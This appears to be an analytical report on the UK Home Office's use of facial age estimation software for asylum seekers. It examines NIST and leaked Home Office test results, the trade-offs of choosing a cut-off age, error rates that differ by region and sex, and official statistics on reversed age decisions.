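A fully mature bone gives only a minimum age, which is the age of the youngest person observed at that stage. A fully mature collarbone is therefore strong evidence of adulthood, while a face estimate has no comparable minimum. A mature knee is much weaker evidence, since half of females have one by 17.3 years. Combining body parts gives stronger evidence. At 18, about 25% of males have a mature knee and 11% have mature wisdom teeth, but only about 3% would have both if the two develop independently at a given age.

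Software can also estimate bone age from X-rays of the left hand and wrist, and paediatricians use a program called BoneXpert to do this. Its makers designed it to check children's development, and the committee wanted further validation before anyone used it on asylum seekers. In the same report, the committee judged that facial age estimation needed more extensive evaluation and was unsuitable for use in the short term.

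Reading scans more consistently would reduce disagreement about a bone's stage of development, but people reach the same stage at different ages. In the study behind the wrist figure, which followed 119 Swiss boys, 28% had mature wrists on their 18th birthday and 11% still did not on their 20th. Poverty, nutrition and disease may affect the timing more than ethnic origin does, and a scan does not show how much any of them slowed or sped up a particular person's growth. Estimates from faces have the same limitation, so neither method can give an exact age.

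## How accurate the estimates are near 18, and for whom they fail

According to the Home Office guide, even the best systems have an "error margin" of about 2.5 years at ages 16 to 18. The figure appears in the guide's account of tests by NIST, the best-known independent tester of this software. In June 2026, journalists published the findings of a leaked Home Office test of seven products and analysed how Cognitec, the department's chosen supplier, had performed in NIST's latest round.

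### NIST's continuing test

Developers anywhere can enter the test for free. They send NIST an encrypted copy of their software, at most once every four months, and NIST runs it on about 11 million photographs from US government files. The photographs come from four sources, which NIST (2026) describes on its results page for Cognitec's newest version. The error columns below show the mean absolute error, in years, for people aged 18 to 24. They come from the August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues, which covered 33 versions of software, up from the original six.

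| Photographs | Where officials took them | Size and quality | Cognitec's 2025 version | Best and worst of 33 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | US consulates in Mexico | 252 × 300 pixels; a few are pictures of printed photographs | 2.6 | 2.6 to 10.5 |
| Mugshot | US police, after an arrest | Usually 480 × 640 pixels; mostly well posed | 2.4 | 1.9 to 7.5 |
| Office | US immigration offices | 300 × 300 pixels; plain background, no glasses | 2.5 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
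| Border | US border crossings, by webcam | 240 × 300 pixels; often turned heads and poor light | 3.1 | 2.4 to 5.7 |

Results vary far more from product to product than Cognitec's do from one set of photographs to another. However, NIST tests prototypes, and the product a customer buys may be slightly different.

Besides the average error, NIST publishes the share of estimates within a given number of years of the true age, and the share of people of a given age whom the software places at or above a cut-off. It also records how often the software gives no estimate. Jumio's product gave no estimate for 4.3% of border photographs, but every other version gave one for at least 99.8% of them, including the dark and badly angled ones.

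Accuracy improved in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, which added software from four developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Innovatrics reduced its average error for East Africans of both sexes to below 3.5 years. Cognitec reduced its error for East African women and entered the top five for estimating ages 13 to 16. Cognitec (2025) had announced the previous August that its earlier version ranked first when results were averaged over both sexes and six regions. By January 2026 it was second on the regional measure, behind Regula, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

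No product ranks first on every measure. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the groups tested, the image resolution and the cut-off. Still, Cognitec is clearly one of the stronger entrants, so its errors near 18 are not simply the result of a poor product.

### What an error of 2.5 years means near 18

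The Home Office does not define its "error margin", but POST treats the figure as a mean absolute error. If that is right, many individual errors are larger.

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 2.5 years corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.5 × √(π/2), or about 3.1 years. By this rough calculation, software with a cut-off age of 18 would class about 26% of children who have just turned 16 as adults, because its estimates for them would be at least two years too high. It would do the same to about 37% of those who have just turned 17. If the software also overestimated teenagers' ages by a year on average, with the same spread, these figures would rise to about 37% and 50%.

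The guide adds that exact estimates are less accurate around 16 to 18 than at other ages. This is doubtful, since the guide gives a best overall error of 3.1 years for visa photographs, which is larger than 2.5 years. Errors measured in years tend to grow with age. In Hanaoka and colleagues' tests on visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 0.34 years for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Around 16 to 18, however, an ordinary error of a year or two can change a person's legal status.

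The same reasoning applies to the guide's more reassuring claim that software is better at judging whether someone is above a threshold than at estimating their exact age. This is bound to look true in a group of all ages, because most people are so far from 18 that even a large error leaves them on the correct side. A 17-year-old is close enough to 18 that a small error can put them on the wrong side.

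### The leaked Home Office test

The Home Office has tested this software on its own photographs but has not published the results. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, investigated the test with WIRED and The Independent. The Home Office refused a freedom of information request for the test report, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue, according to the newsroom's *Asylum by Algorithm*. The journalists then obtained a leaked copy, dated April 2025, before the department had bought any software.

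Officials had run seven algorithms on 2.5 million images. Most were photographs from visa and residence permit records, and a smaller subset showed asylum seekers. About 500 people in the data also had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when age disputes usually begin. The report mainly discusses the results of the "best performing supplier" but does not state whether this was Cognitec or another company, so readers cannot treat its findings as a second test of the software the department later bought.

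The best algorithm tended to overestimate children's ages. Its average estimate for 17-year-olds was above 18, and it performed worse on female faces. The largest errors involved people from Sub-Saharan Africa. For men from the region, the average error was double that of other groups, and for girls under 18 it was 4.6 years. Lighthouse Reports points out that an error of that size could give a 14-year-old girl an estimated age of 18.6. The example fairly illustrates the size of the error, but it does not show what share of these girls the software would class as adults.

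The finding matters because Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group in the UK's age assessments in 2025. Their number rose from 163 in 2015 to 2,331 in 2025, according to *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed*. The errors may be larger in practice than in the test. WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks* notes that the results come mainly from high-quality photographs of people with documents, nearly the opposite of the situation on arrival.

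Outside experts have had little chance to examine any of this. Days before ministers announced the plan in July 2025, the Home Office disbanded the scientific committee that had advised it on X-rays and scans. Two former members told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had consulted them about the software and that they had serious doubts about it. One of them, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspected the department wanted to avoid their scrutiny, because "we would have been quite damning about it". The Home Office has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its testing and trial reports.

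### How Cognitec's software classed 16-year-olds

Because the leaked report does not name its best supplier, Lighthouse Reports turned to NIST for evidence on Cognitec, which had submitted a new version to NIST on 30 April 2026. NIST publishes the results as interactive charts, and the journalists extracted the numbers from the web page's code. They focused on 16-year-olds because the charts that show results at every cut-off cover only ages 16 and 25.

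With a cut-off age of 18, the software classed more than two thirds of the 16-year-olds in border photographs as adults. Even on the good office photographs, it misclassified more than a third. Jha attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked Home Office report, but the figure comes from this analysis of NIST's data.

The journalists could also work out the full spread of the software's estimates, which NIST does not give directly in those charts. For each cut-off age, a chart shows the share of 16-year-olds whose estimate was at or above it. Write this share as S(t) for a cut-off of t years. The share with an estimated age between t and t + 1 is then:

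S(t) − S(t + 1)

In Lighthouse Reports' example, 70% of the 16-year-olds have an estimate of 17 or more and 60% have one of 18 or more, so 10% must have been estimated at 17. Repeating this subtraction at every age gives the full distribution of estimates without assuming its shape. It cannot recover any particular person's estimate or show how the software treats 17-year-olds.

The curve also gives the median, the age at which S(t) falls to 50%. If more than two thirds of the estimates on border photographs are 18 or over, the median must be at least 18, so the typical 16-year-old in these photographs got an estimate more than a year too high. Random scatter around the correct age could not produce this, so the software must tend to overestimate age on these pictures.

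The rate for 17-year-olds is probably higher still. Hanaoka and colleagues found in their 2025 results that the share of children the software placed at 25 or over rose steadily with true age for nearly every product. For Cognitec's earlier version, it was 0.3% at age 14, 1.6% at 16 and 2.7% at 17. They caution that a combined rate for under-18s therefore depends heavily on the mix of ages in the sample. A test with many 14-year-olds would make any product look safer than it would be for a group of mostly 16- and 17-year-olds.

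### Differences between regions and sexes

NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. It does not measure skin tone from the photographs, partly because software may respond to many other features, such as the shape of the jaw or cheekbones. Across all NIST's datasets, according to Lighthouse Reports, Cognitec's new version classed more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern Europeans. The gap is wider, in relative terms, at higher cut-off ages. Europeans were less than 2% of the asylum seekers who had age assessments in 2025.

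NIST's regional results leave out some nationalities. The East African group consists of people from Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, and the South Asian group includes people from Afghanistan, but none of the six groups includes people from Eritrea, Iran or Syria. Regional averages may also hide differences between countries in the same region.

Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, the company said that demographic differences affect every algorithm in NIST's test and that their causes are "extremely complex and often related to image quality issues". It said that its own differences are low for software of similar accuracy, and that it was working to reduce them through new testing methods,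 changes to the loss function and more diverse data.

Readers can check some of this, at least for older versions, in the report by Hanaoka and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds in office photographs whom each of five versions estimated to be 25 or over. These are severe errors, of about eight years, and the rates would be far higher with a cut-off of 18.

| Software version | West African males | Eastern European males | East African females | Eastern European females |
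|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec (2025) | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Regula | 3% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Neurotechnology, earlier | 84% | 6% | 39% | 12% |
| Neurotechnology, later | 10% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Dermalog, second version | 5% | 6% | 11% | 31% |

Cognitec is right that other products also treat groups differently, and its gaps resemble those of Regula, a similarly accurate rival. But the groups with the higher error rates vary by product. Dermalog's software made this error almost three times as often with Eastern European girls as with East African girls. Between two versions, Neurotechnology cut its error rate for West African boys from 84% to 10%, while its rate for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%. Developers can evidently change which groups their software fails, so a high error rate for African children is not inherent to the technology.

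Image quality cannot easily explain the whole gap either. The differences in the table come from office photographs with controlled lighting and plain backgrounds, so quality could be the cause only if the pictures of African applicants were worse than those of other people photographed under the same standards. That is possible, but Hanaoka and colleagues did not test it.

The evidence on sex is less consistent. The Home Office guide notes that NIST almost always found higher error rates for female faces but did not investigate why. Lighthouse Reports found that Cognitec's new version misclassified 16-year-old girls more often than boys on office photographs, but misclassified boys more often on border photographs. A single adjustment for sex would therefore help in one setting and could do harm in the other.

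### Poor photographs and hard journeys

The best evidence on photograph quality comes from NIST's border and office pictures, because they show the same people. How much a bad photograph matters evidently depends on the software. For ages 18 to 24, most of the 33 software versions in the 2025 report had a larger average error on the border pictures than on the office ones. The average error rose from 3.4 to 5.6 years for Jumio's product and from 2.5 to 3.1 for Cognitec's, but nine versions did slightly better on the border pictures.

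Hanaoka and colleagues did not work out which faults in the border pictures make the estimates less accurate. The border pictures differ from the visa photographs in lighting, sharpness, head angle and size all at once. The centres of the eyes are on average only 38 pixels apart in the border pictures, compared with 69 in the visa photographs. Other experiments in the same report show that small changes can affect the estimates. One of the researchers made a 60-second video of his own face, and the estimates varied from frame to frame even while he sat almost still. They varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

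The leaked Home Office report says that stress-induced ageing from trauma or travel also appears to affect the accuracy of facial age estimates for asylum seekers. The Home Office could not test this systematically. It had photographs of about 500 people taken at first encounter and again months later, but the early ones were "routinely worse" in quality. The people had also rested and recovered by the later date, so any improvement in accuracy could be due to either their recovery or the better photographs.

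To separate the two effects, officials could photograph each new arrival twice on the same day, once with the equipment at the landing site and once in a proper booth. Any difference between the two age estimates would come from the photograph. Repeating the booth photograph months later would show the effect of recovery, after allowing for ordinary ageing.

If poor photographs cause most of the error, the Home Office could reduce it with better lighting, a better camera and a rule that rejects bad pictures. If exhaustion and trauma cause most of it by changing how old people look, better photographs would not correct it. NIST's data suggest that poor photographs alone can cause a lot of error, since its border pictures show ordinary travellers rather than people who have just crossed the Channel in a small boat. The data cannot be used to estimate how much error hardship would add.

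### Why vendors report smaller errors

Companies often publish much better figures than these. In its white paper, Yoti (2025), a British firm whose software many websites use, reports a mean absolute error of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17 and says its software correctly places 99.3% of that group under 21. Yoti does not supply the Home Office, but its paper is useful because it gives the company's own results alongside NIST's.

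| Ages | Yoti's own photographs | NIST mugshots | NIST office photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 17 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 18 to 24 | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |

Yoti attributes the gap mainly to the pictures. It trains its software mostly on selfies, and its capture program checks the light and the pose before accepting one. The program produces a closely cropped face of 720 by 800 pixels, while NIST's office photographs measure 300 by 300. An outside test supports this explanation. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certifier, tested Yoti's September 2024 model on mobile phone photographs and found an average error of 1.1 years for 18-year-olds. When NIST tested the same model on visa photographs from Mexico, the error at that age was 2.63 years. In NIST's January 2026 results, a newer Yoti model had an error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to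 30 in NIST's sharper mugshots, according to Biometric Update.

The tests use different people as well as different pictures. Yoti uses about 120,000 images of its own app's users, whose ages it has confirmed from government documents. These people chose to take part and could retake a poor selfie. Yoti also groups faces by three skin tones, whereas NIST groups them by region of birth, so their group results can't be compared directly. Yoti's average error for girls aged 13 to 17 rises from 1.0 year for the lightest skin tone to 1.5 for the darkest, though the company claims "no discernible bias" in how often it estimates that teenagers are under 21.

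Yoti's low figures are therefore believable for a cooperative person with a good phone, but they are weak evidence of how accurate the software would be on a webcam picture of someone who has just landed. NIST's border photographs are a closer match, but they show travellers in general, whereas officers would use the software on people whose claimed age they already doubt, often because those people look older. Age estimation software partly reproduces human impressions, so it probably overestimates many of the same faces. If it does, the child-as-adult rate among age-disputed 16-year-olds would be higher than in NIST's data. This rate would be hard to measure directly, because few of these young people have a document that proves their age.

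## How the choice of cut-off age shifts the errors

An authority that uses this software can choose a cut-off age above 18 and class as adults only people whose estimated age reaches it. With the same software and photographs, raising the cut-off means that fewer children are classed as adults but more adults are classed as children. The leaked test report acknowledges this trade-off, according to Lighthouse Reports.

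### The same margin in a shop and at the border

Shops and websites that have to keep out under-18s commonly ask anyone whose estimated age is below 25 for other proof of age. POST describes the extra years as a margin of error that makes it less likely that a child gets in. Hanaoka and colleagues call the seven-year margin conventional, and note that the right margin depends on the legal age limit and the software's accuracy. Because of the margin, a 22-year-old customer has to spend a minute finding a driving licence.

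At the border, the person being assessed says they are a child. If the cut-off age were 25, an estimate of 22 would not count as evidence of adulthood, and the person would keep the benefit of the doubt. The margin guards against mistaking a child for an adult, whether that mistake would let a 17-year-old into a bar or keep one out of the care system.

Mistaking an adult for a child has different consequences in asylum cases, because a 22-year-old without papers has no licence to show. An officer who treats them as a child refers them to a council, and they may live among children for weeks before social workers finish an assessment. That referral serves the same purpose as the shop's identity check, and in both settings only people estimated to be below the cut-off get the second check. A child estimated to be above it can buy alcohol in the shop, or is placed in adult accommodation in the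 asylum system.

Error rates also depend on whether an estimate equal to the cut-off passes. NIST counts an estimate of 25 as passing a cut-off of 25. The developer Unissey built a yes-or-no function that required more than 25, which meant at least 26 because its software gives only whole years. On border photographs, this stricter rule reduced the share of boys aged 14 to 17 who passed from 8% to 4.4%.

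### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any product. They use the same bell curve of errors as the earlier estimate for a cut-off of 18, with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, a standard deviation of about 3.13 and no average bias. The chance that a person of true age *a* gets an estimate at or above a cut-off age *t* is then:

chance = 1 − Φ((t − a) / 3.13)

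Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With a cut-off of 21, z for someone who has just turned 17 is 4 / 3.13, or 1.28, and about 10% of the curve lies above that point.

| Cut-off age | 17-year-old classed as an adult | 22-year-old classed as a child |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 10% |
| 21 | 10% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 83% |

In a group with 100 people of each age, raising the cut-off from 18 to 21 prevents 27 children from being misclassified as adults and causes 27 more adults to be misclassified as children, or one adult per child. Raising it from 21 to 25 protects about 10 more children and misclassifies about 46 more adults, or nearly five per child. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to put a child in adult accommodation than to put a 22-year-old in a children's home, and on how quickly somebody would notice each mistake.

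Real software needs wider margins than the example suggests. Hanaoka and colleagues used the good photographs from immigration offices to work out the cut-off age each product would need to keep its errors on 17-year-olds below a given level. Cognitec's 2025 version needed a cut-off of 23 for an error rate below 10%, 24 for 5% and 27 for 1%. The bell curve gives about 21, 22 and 24. Part of the difference arises because NIST's 17-year-olds are on average about seventeen and a half. The rest arises because the software overestimated ages on average, or made large overestimates more often than a bell curve predicts. Across the 33 versions, the cut-off needed for a 1% error rate ranged from 26 to 36, so a cut-off that keeps errors below 1% with one product can allow many more with another.

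The error rate at a given cut-off also depends on the camera. With a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's 2025 version classed 0.5% of boys aged 14 to 17 as adults in office photographs and 5.1% in border photographs. For girls the figures were 1.4% and 5.0%. Officials who choose a cut-off from tests on good photographs and then use a webcam at the dockside could get several times as many errors as they planned for.

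The measured effect on young adults is just as large. In the office photographs, the same software estimated that 87.5% of 20-year-olds were under 25. Hanaoka and colleagues also report that a cut-off of 25 inconveniences only 13.9% of adults, but that average gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, and most people in that range look well over 25. The average is useful for a supermarket, which serves adults of all ages, but less so for assessing people who claim to be under 18, because few of them are middle-aged.

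The report describes its summary figure for children as a weighted average that counts 17-year-olds most, because older teenagers are more likely to try to get past an age check. It offers the weights only as an illustration for local analysts to replace. For Cognitec at a cut-off of 25, the published average is 0.6%. However, the published numbers match weights that count 14-year-olds most. Applying the weights described in the text to the report's rates by age gives about 2.2%.

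Better software lets an authority choose a lower cut-off for the same risk. In 2014 NIST found that the most accurate algorithm then, also from Cognitec, gave a 17-year-old a 29% chance of passing for 21. According to Biometric Update, new software from Dermalog had the lowest error rate at a cut-off of 25 in the May 2026 update, at 1.7%. Officials would therefore have to revisit any cut-off whenever they changed the software.

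### Why the gap between groups narrows while the ratio grows

Now suppose the software overestimates the ages of people in one group by two years on average, with the same spread of errors. Its estimates for 17-year-olds in that group centre on 19.

| Cut-off age | 17-year-old classed as an adult, no bias | 17-year-old classed as an adult, age overestimated by two years | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
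|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 10.1% | 26.2% | 16 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.53% | 2.8% | 2 | 5 |

The gap between the two rates is widest at 18, halfway between the centres of the two curves, and shrinks at higher cut-offs because both rates approach zero. The ratio keeps growing because a bell curve thins out faster and faster away from its centre. A 17-year-old in the first group needs an overestimate of eight years to reach 25. In the other group, estimates already average two years too high, so a further six are enough, and errors of six years are about five times as common as errors of eight.

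Lighthouse Reports found this pattern in NIST's results for Cognitec's 2026 version. With a cut-off of 18, the software was more than twice as likely to class a 16-year-old as an adult if the teenager was West African rather than Eastern European. With a cut-off of 24, it was more than ten times as likely.

A constant bias is enough to produce a jump of that size. Suppose the software classes 55% of the West African 16-year-olds and 22% of the Eastern Europeans as adults at 18, which fits the newsroom's description of "more than half" and "less than a quarter". With the spread used above, the two groups' average estimates would be 18.4 and 15.6 years. At a cut-off of 24, the rates would be 3.7% and 0.36%, a ratio of about ten. The ratio grows even if the bias is no larger at 24 than at 18, because the same 2.8-year difference in averages produces a larger ratio far from the centre of the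 curve.

Ratios between such small rates are also unstable. In the 2025 results on office photographs, Cognitec's earlier version classified about 6% (±3 percentage points) of 16-year-old West African girls as 25 or over, and none of the Eastern European girls of the same age. The ratio between those two rates is undefined, but a single misclassified Eastern European girl would have made it very large.

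Lighthouse Reports is right that a higher cut-off increases the relative disparity, meaning that the children still misclassified would come increasingly from the groups whose ages the software overestimates. But a lower cut-off would not be fairer to West African children. In the reconstruction above, raising the cut-off from 18 to 24 reduces the number classed as adults from 55 in every 100 to about 4.

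An authority could give each group its own cut-off. In the two-year example, a cut-off of 27 for the overestimated group would be equivalent to 25 for the other. But officers would have to decide which group an undocumented person belongs to and treat people differently by origin, and the correction would change with the software and the camera. A single cut-off, set for the group whose children are most often mistaken for adults, avoids this, although more adults would pass as children. The average error rate is a poor guide to setting it. At a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's 2025 version misclassified 2.7% of 17-year-olds on average across regions and sexes, but about 9% of West African girls.

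### What an "adult" result is worth

An officer who gets an "adult" result needs to know how likely it is that the person really is an adult. The error rates alone cannot answer this, because the answer also depends on how many adults are among the people scanned. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let *p* be the share of adults among those scanned, *c* the child-as-adult rate, and *d* the share of adults whom the software classes as adults. Then:

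share of "adult" results that are children = c(1 − p) / (c(1 − p) + d × p)

If the unbiased software from the example assesses 500 people aged 17 and 500 aged 22 with a cut-off of 18, it classes about 187 of the children and 450 of the adults as adults. About 29% of the 637 people classed as adults are therefore children. The next table repeats the calculation for other mixtures.

| Adults among those scanned | Children among "adult" results, cut-off 18 | Cut-off 21 | Cut-off 25 |
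|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 29% | 14% | 3% |
| 20% | 63% | 39% | 11% |

Every row uses the same software. If it overestimated the group's ages by two years, the figures in the middle row would rise to 39%, 24% and 7%, so an "adult" result would be weaker evidence at every cut-off that someone in that group is an adult.

Nobody knows the true share of adults among age-disputed people. POST reports that officials initially assessed 43% of about 6,400 people as adults in the year to March 2026. In the second half of 2025, 17% of adult decisions were later reversed. If that rate is typical, about 36% of the total were assessed as adults and not reclassified. This estimate leaves out adults whom officials first accepted as children, and it includes any children who were wrongly assessed as adults and never reassessed. EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics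 as Helen Bamber Foundation warns* adds that hundreds of cases were still pending.

The share would also depend on whom officers chose to scan. If they scanned everyone whose age they doubted, the group would include many people who are clearly in their thirties, and most "adult" results would be right, but officers would learn nothing new from them. If they scanned only people they were unsure about, as ministers have suggested, the share of adults could be much lower. Jha cites an extreme case from an official inspection. Of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and whose cases councils later decided, only seven were adults. That group was small and highly selected, but in a group with the same mixture and the ages in the example, 57% of the people given an "adult" result at a cut-off of 18 would be children.

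A high cut-off makes an "adult" result more reliable but an estimate below the cut-off nearly uninformative. In a group with equal numbers of 17- and 22-year-olds, 86% of people with estimates below 18 are children, compared with 54% of those with estimates below 25, which is barely above the 50% in the whole group. Officers would have to treat "below 25" as neither supporting the person's claim nor casting doubt on it.

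### No announced cut-off

The Home Office has not announced a cut-off age for the border, and Lighthouse Reports leaves open whether the department will choose one. The Home Office guide mentions only a margin for border use "similar to that applied by immigration officers". Those officers' test, "significantly over 18", does not specify a number either. The guide also leaves open whether officers would see an estimated age, a range, or a yes or no.

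With a published cut-off, anyone could look up the error rate for 16-year-olds in NIST's charts for the current version of Cognitec's software. If there were no cut-off, each officer would have to decide what an estimate of 22 means. One might treat it as proof of adulthood and another might consider it well within the margin of error, so nobody could calculate in advance how often children would be classed as adults.

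In the worked example, a cut-off of 21 still classes one in ten 17-year-olds as adults, and Cognitec's 2025 version needed a cut-off of 23 to get below that rate, even on good photographs. Existing guidance treats people between 16 and 20 as borderline cases, but that range refers to actual ages and the software gives only estimates, so the guidance does not by itself support a cut-off of 21.

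## What later human assessments show about first decisions

Few people whose age is disputed have a document that could prove it, so the evidence on mistaken age decisions comes mainly from reassessments. None of these decisions involved software.

### The first official figures

In UK Parliament's *Migrants* (2026), the Home Office told an MP that it has no figures on reversals for people first assessed before July 2025 because it was changing its casework system. It published the first set in May 2026, covering people whose first age assessment began between July and December 2025 and showing where their cases stood in April 2026.

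First assessments classed 1,885 of these people as adults. By April, 949 of them had started or finished a second assessment. Assessors had found that 326 of the 949 were children. Another 377 were still waiting for a result, and the last 246 had apparently kept their adult status. The remaining 936 of the 1,885 had no further assessment on record.

The Home Office headline figure of 17% is the 326 people found to be children as a share of all 1,885. This calculation treats the first decision as right for everyone without a new result. Among the 572 people with a new result, 57% were found to be children. If the same share of people with pending cases were found to be children, there would be about 215 more, bringing the total to 541, or 29% of the 1,885. The table shows estimates under other assumptions.

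| Children among the 377 pending cases | Children among the 936 with no reassessment | Total children | Share of the 1,885 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 326 | 17% |
| 57% | None | 541 | 29% |
| All | None | 703 | 37% |
| 57% | 10% | 634 | 34% |
| 57% | 57% | 1,074 | 57% |

None of these is the true error rate, because nobody knows how many of the 936 were children. It is very unlikely to be 57%, because a 35-year-old man who falsely claimed to be a child at the border has little reason to repeat the claim to a social worker, and the charities and lawyers who bring cases to councils probably concentrate on people who look young or have some evidence. It is also unlikely to be zero, because some children never find anyone to take up their case. Finding the true rate would require reassessing a random sample of everyone classed as an adult.

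A council can accept an obvious child's claimed age quickly, while a full assessment takes weeks, so the decided cases may also include a higher share of obvious children than the pending ones. If so, 29% is too high a forecast for the pending cases, though it still leaves out any children among the 936.

In *First-ever Home Office data reveals hundreds of child refugees wrongly treated as adults* (Dorling), the Helen Bamber Foundation attributes all 1,885 decisions to border officials. However, the official figures cover first assessments of every type, including council assessments of people who said on arrival that they were adults and later claimed to be children. Border officers probably made most of the 1,885 decisions, since theirs is usually the first assessment. Some of those decisions did not depend on an officer's judgement of appearance. In the nine months to March 2026, 274 of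 the 2,179 adult outcomes at the border, about one in eight, came from people who signed a statement that they were 18 or over.

### The share of children whom officials misjudged

The 17% is a share of adult decisions, whereas the child-as-adult rate is a share of children. The official figures give a rough minimum for that rate. In the second half of 2025, 3,720 people had a first assessment, and at most 1,835 of them were found to be children or were to be treated as children for the time being. If all 1,835 were children, the 326 known mistakes would mean a child-as-adult rate of 15%. Any adults among the 1,835 or children among the pending cases would raise the rate. With 541 mistakes instead of 326, it would be at least 23%.

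These percentages cannot be fairly compared with the software's error rates in NIST's tests. Officers can leave a doubtful case undecided, whereas a cut-off age classifies everyone as above or below it. Officers also see children of all ages, while the worst published figures for the software are for 16-year-olds alone. A fair test would run the software on the people officers assessed and compare both sets of results with the best later evidence of their age.

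### Later revisions

The May figures were an early count. The Home Office said then that it would update the table of first and latest outcomes every August, to give slower cases time to finish. It revised its age assessment data on 27 August 2026, according to its *Immigration system statistics data tables* (2023), a page it keeps up to date. Its *How many people claim asylum in the UK?* (2026), published the same day, does not discuss age assessments. The overturn rate is more likely to have risen than fallen since May, because most new results in the pending cases can only add to the 326 or leave it unchanged.

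### What councils' records add

For the years before these statistics, the main evidence comes from the Helen Bamber Foundation. It sends councils freedom of information requests about young people who say they are children but whom the Home Office has placed in adult accommodation or detention. Dorling reports in *Helen Bamber Foundation welcomes the scrapping of x-rays* that 91 councils in England and Scotland received 1,338 such referrals in 2024. The councils decided 1,224 of these cases and found the young person to be a child in at least 681 (56%). The foundation's figures for the first half of that year appear in the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium's *Lost Childhoods* (2025).

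| Source | Period | Cases with a decision | Children | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Bamber Foundation, 63 councils | January to June 2024 | 493 | 262 | 53% |
| Helen Bamber Foundation, 91 councils | All of 2024 | 1,224 | 681 | 56% |
| Helen Bamber Foundation, 85 councils | 2025 | 1,454 | 755 | 52% |
| Home Office | First assessed July to December 2025 | 572 | 326 | 57% |

The charity and the government collected their data separately, and both found that slightly more than half of the decided cases involved children. This makes it hard to dismiss the charity's figures as campaigning. But both datasets leave out people who never reached a council or the National Age Assessment Board, so their agreement is not evidence about those people.

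The foundation's totals probably undercount the children in adult accommodation. Some councils did not reply or do not keep the data, and the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium left out others that had many referrals but could not confirm the outcomes. The totals may slightly overstate the number of mistakes by border officers, because some of the young people may have told officers that they were adults.

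The scale of the problem does not seem to have changed much. Earlier data from the same campaign show more than 1,300 children wrongly classed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023, or about 72 a month. The monthly averages for 2024 and 2025 were about 57 and 63, though a different number of councils answered each time.

Smaller samples give higher shares. In the inspection sample that Jha cites, councils found 22 children among 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults. That is 76%, but with so few cases, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 88%. *Age assessment full briefing January 2026* (2026), from the British refugee charity HIAS+JCORE, quotes a Refugee Council figure of 94% from 2022. This was the share of the young people the Refugee Council supported whom the Home Office had first classed as adults and local authorities later recognised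 as children. The figure depends heavily on who goes to the Refugee Council for help, so it is a poor measure of how often officers are wrong. The same briefing includes a count from the Greater Manchester Immigration Aid Unit of at least 296 such children in North West England between January 2024 and February 2025, but there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

### How many claimants are adults

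Many of the people whose age officials dispute appear to be adults. Of those first assessed in the year to March 2026, 43% had adult status. The share since 2010 is 40%, ranging from 26% in the year to June 2022 to 64% in the year to March 2011. Many people who contest a decision also do not succeed. Of the 572 people with a new result after a second assessment, 246 were still classed as adults.

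According to the Home Office's notes, the 43% is based on each person's latest recorded date of birth, so it already reflects the reversals recorded by then, although POST describes it as the share whom officials initially assessed as adults. The figures for the second half of 2025 fit this reading. Officials initially assessed 51% of people as adults, and removing the 326 whom later assessors found to be children lowers the share to 42%. Reducing the 43% by 17%, to about 36%, would therefore count the reversals twice.

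Older official statistics could overstate the share of adults because they counted assessments instead of people. In an example from the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, border officers class 100 children as adults and councils later recognise all of them as children. The old method would record 200 disputes, half of them with an adult outcome. The Home Office stopped publishing this series after June 2024 because of concerns about its accuracy, and has since recalculated the figures back to 2010 so that each person counts once.

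The corrected 43% is still uncertain because some people were never reassessed. It includes any children who were wrongly judged to be adults and never reassessed, and leaves out adults whom officials accepted as children and never reassessed. The Home Office's commentary highlights the share of adult decisions that later assessors reversed but gives no matching figure for people first accepted as children and later found to be adults. Anyone mainly worried about adults in foster homes and classrooms would want that figure too.

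### Why first decisions go wrong

Of the 4,275 unaccompanied children who claimed asylum in the year to June 2026, 83% were 16 or 17. Although most were close to 18, an officer who finds a 16-year-old to be significantly over 18 has misjudged their age by well over two years, so reversals of such findings seldom correct small errors. The overturn rate also leaves out some mistakes, because if officers wrongly judge an 18-year-old to be clearly older, the decision still counts as correct.

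Between July 2024 and February 2025, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined how officers make these decisions, and reported the findings in *An inspection of the Home Office's use of age assessments* (2025). His inspectors assessed whether the process was methodical, fair and suitable for children, and whether officers learned from mistakes. They did not try to measure how reliable the decisions were. In *Inspection report published*, the chief inspector, Bolt (2025), concluded that many long-standing concerns about first decisions remained unanswered, and that some had grown worse for people arriving by small boat.

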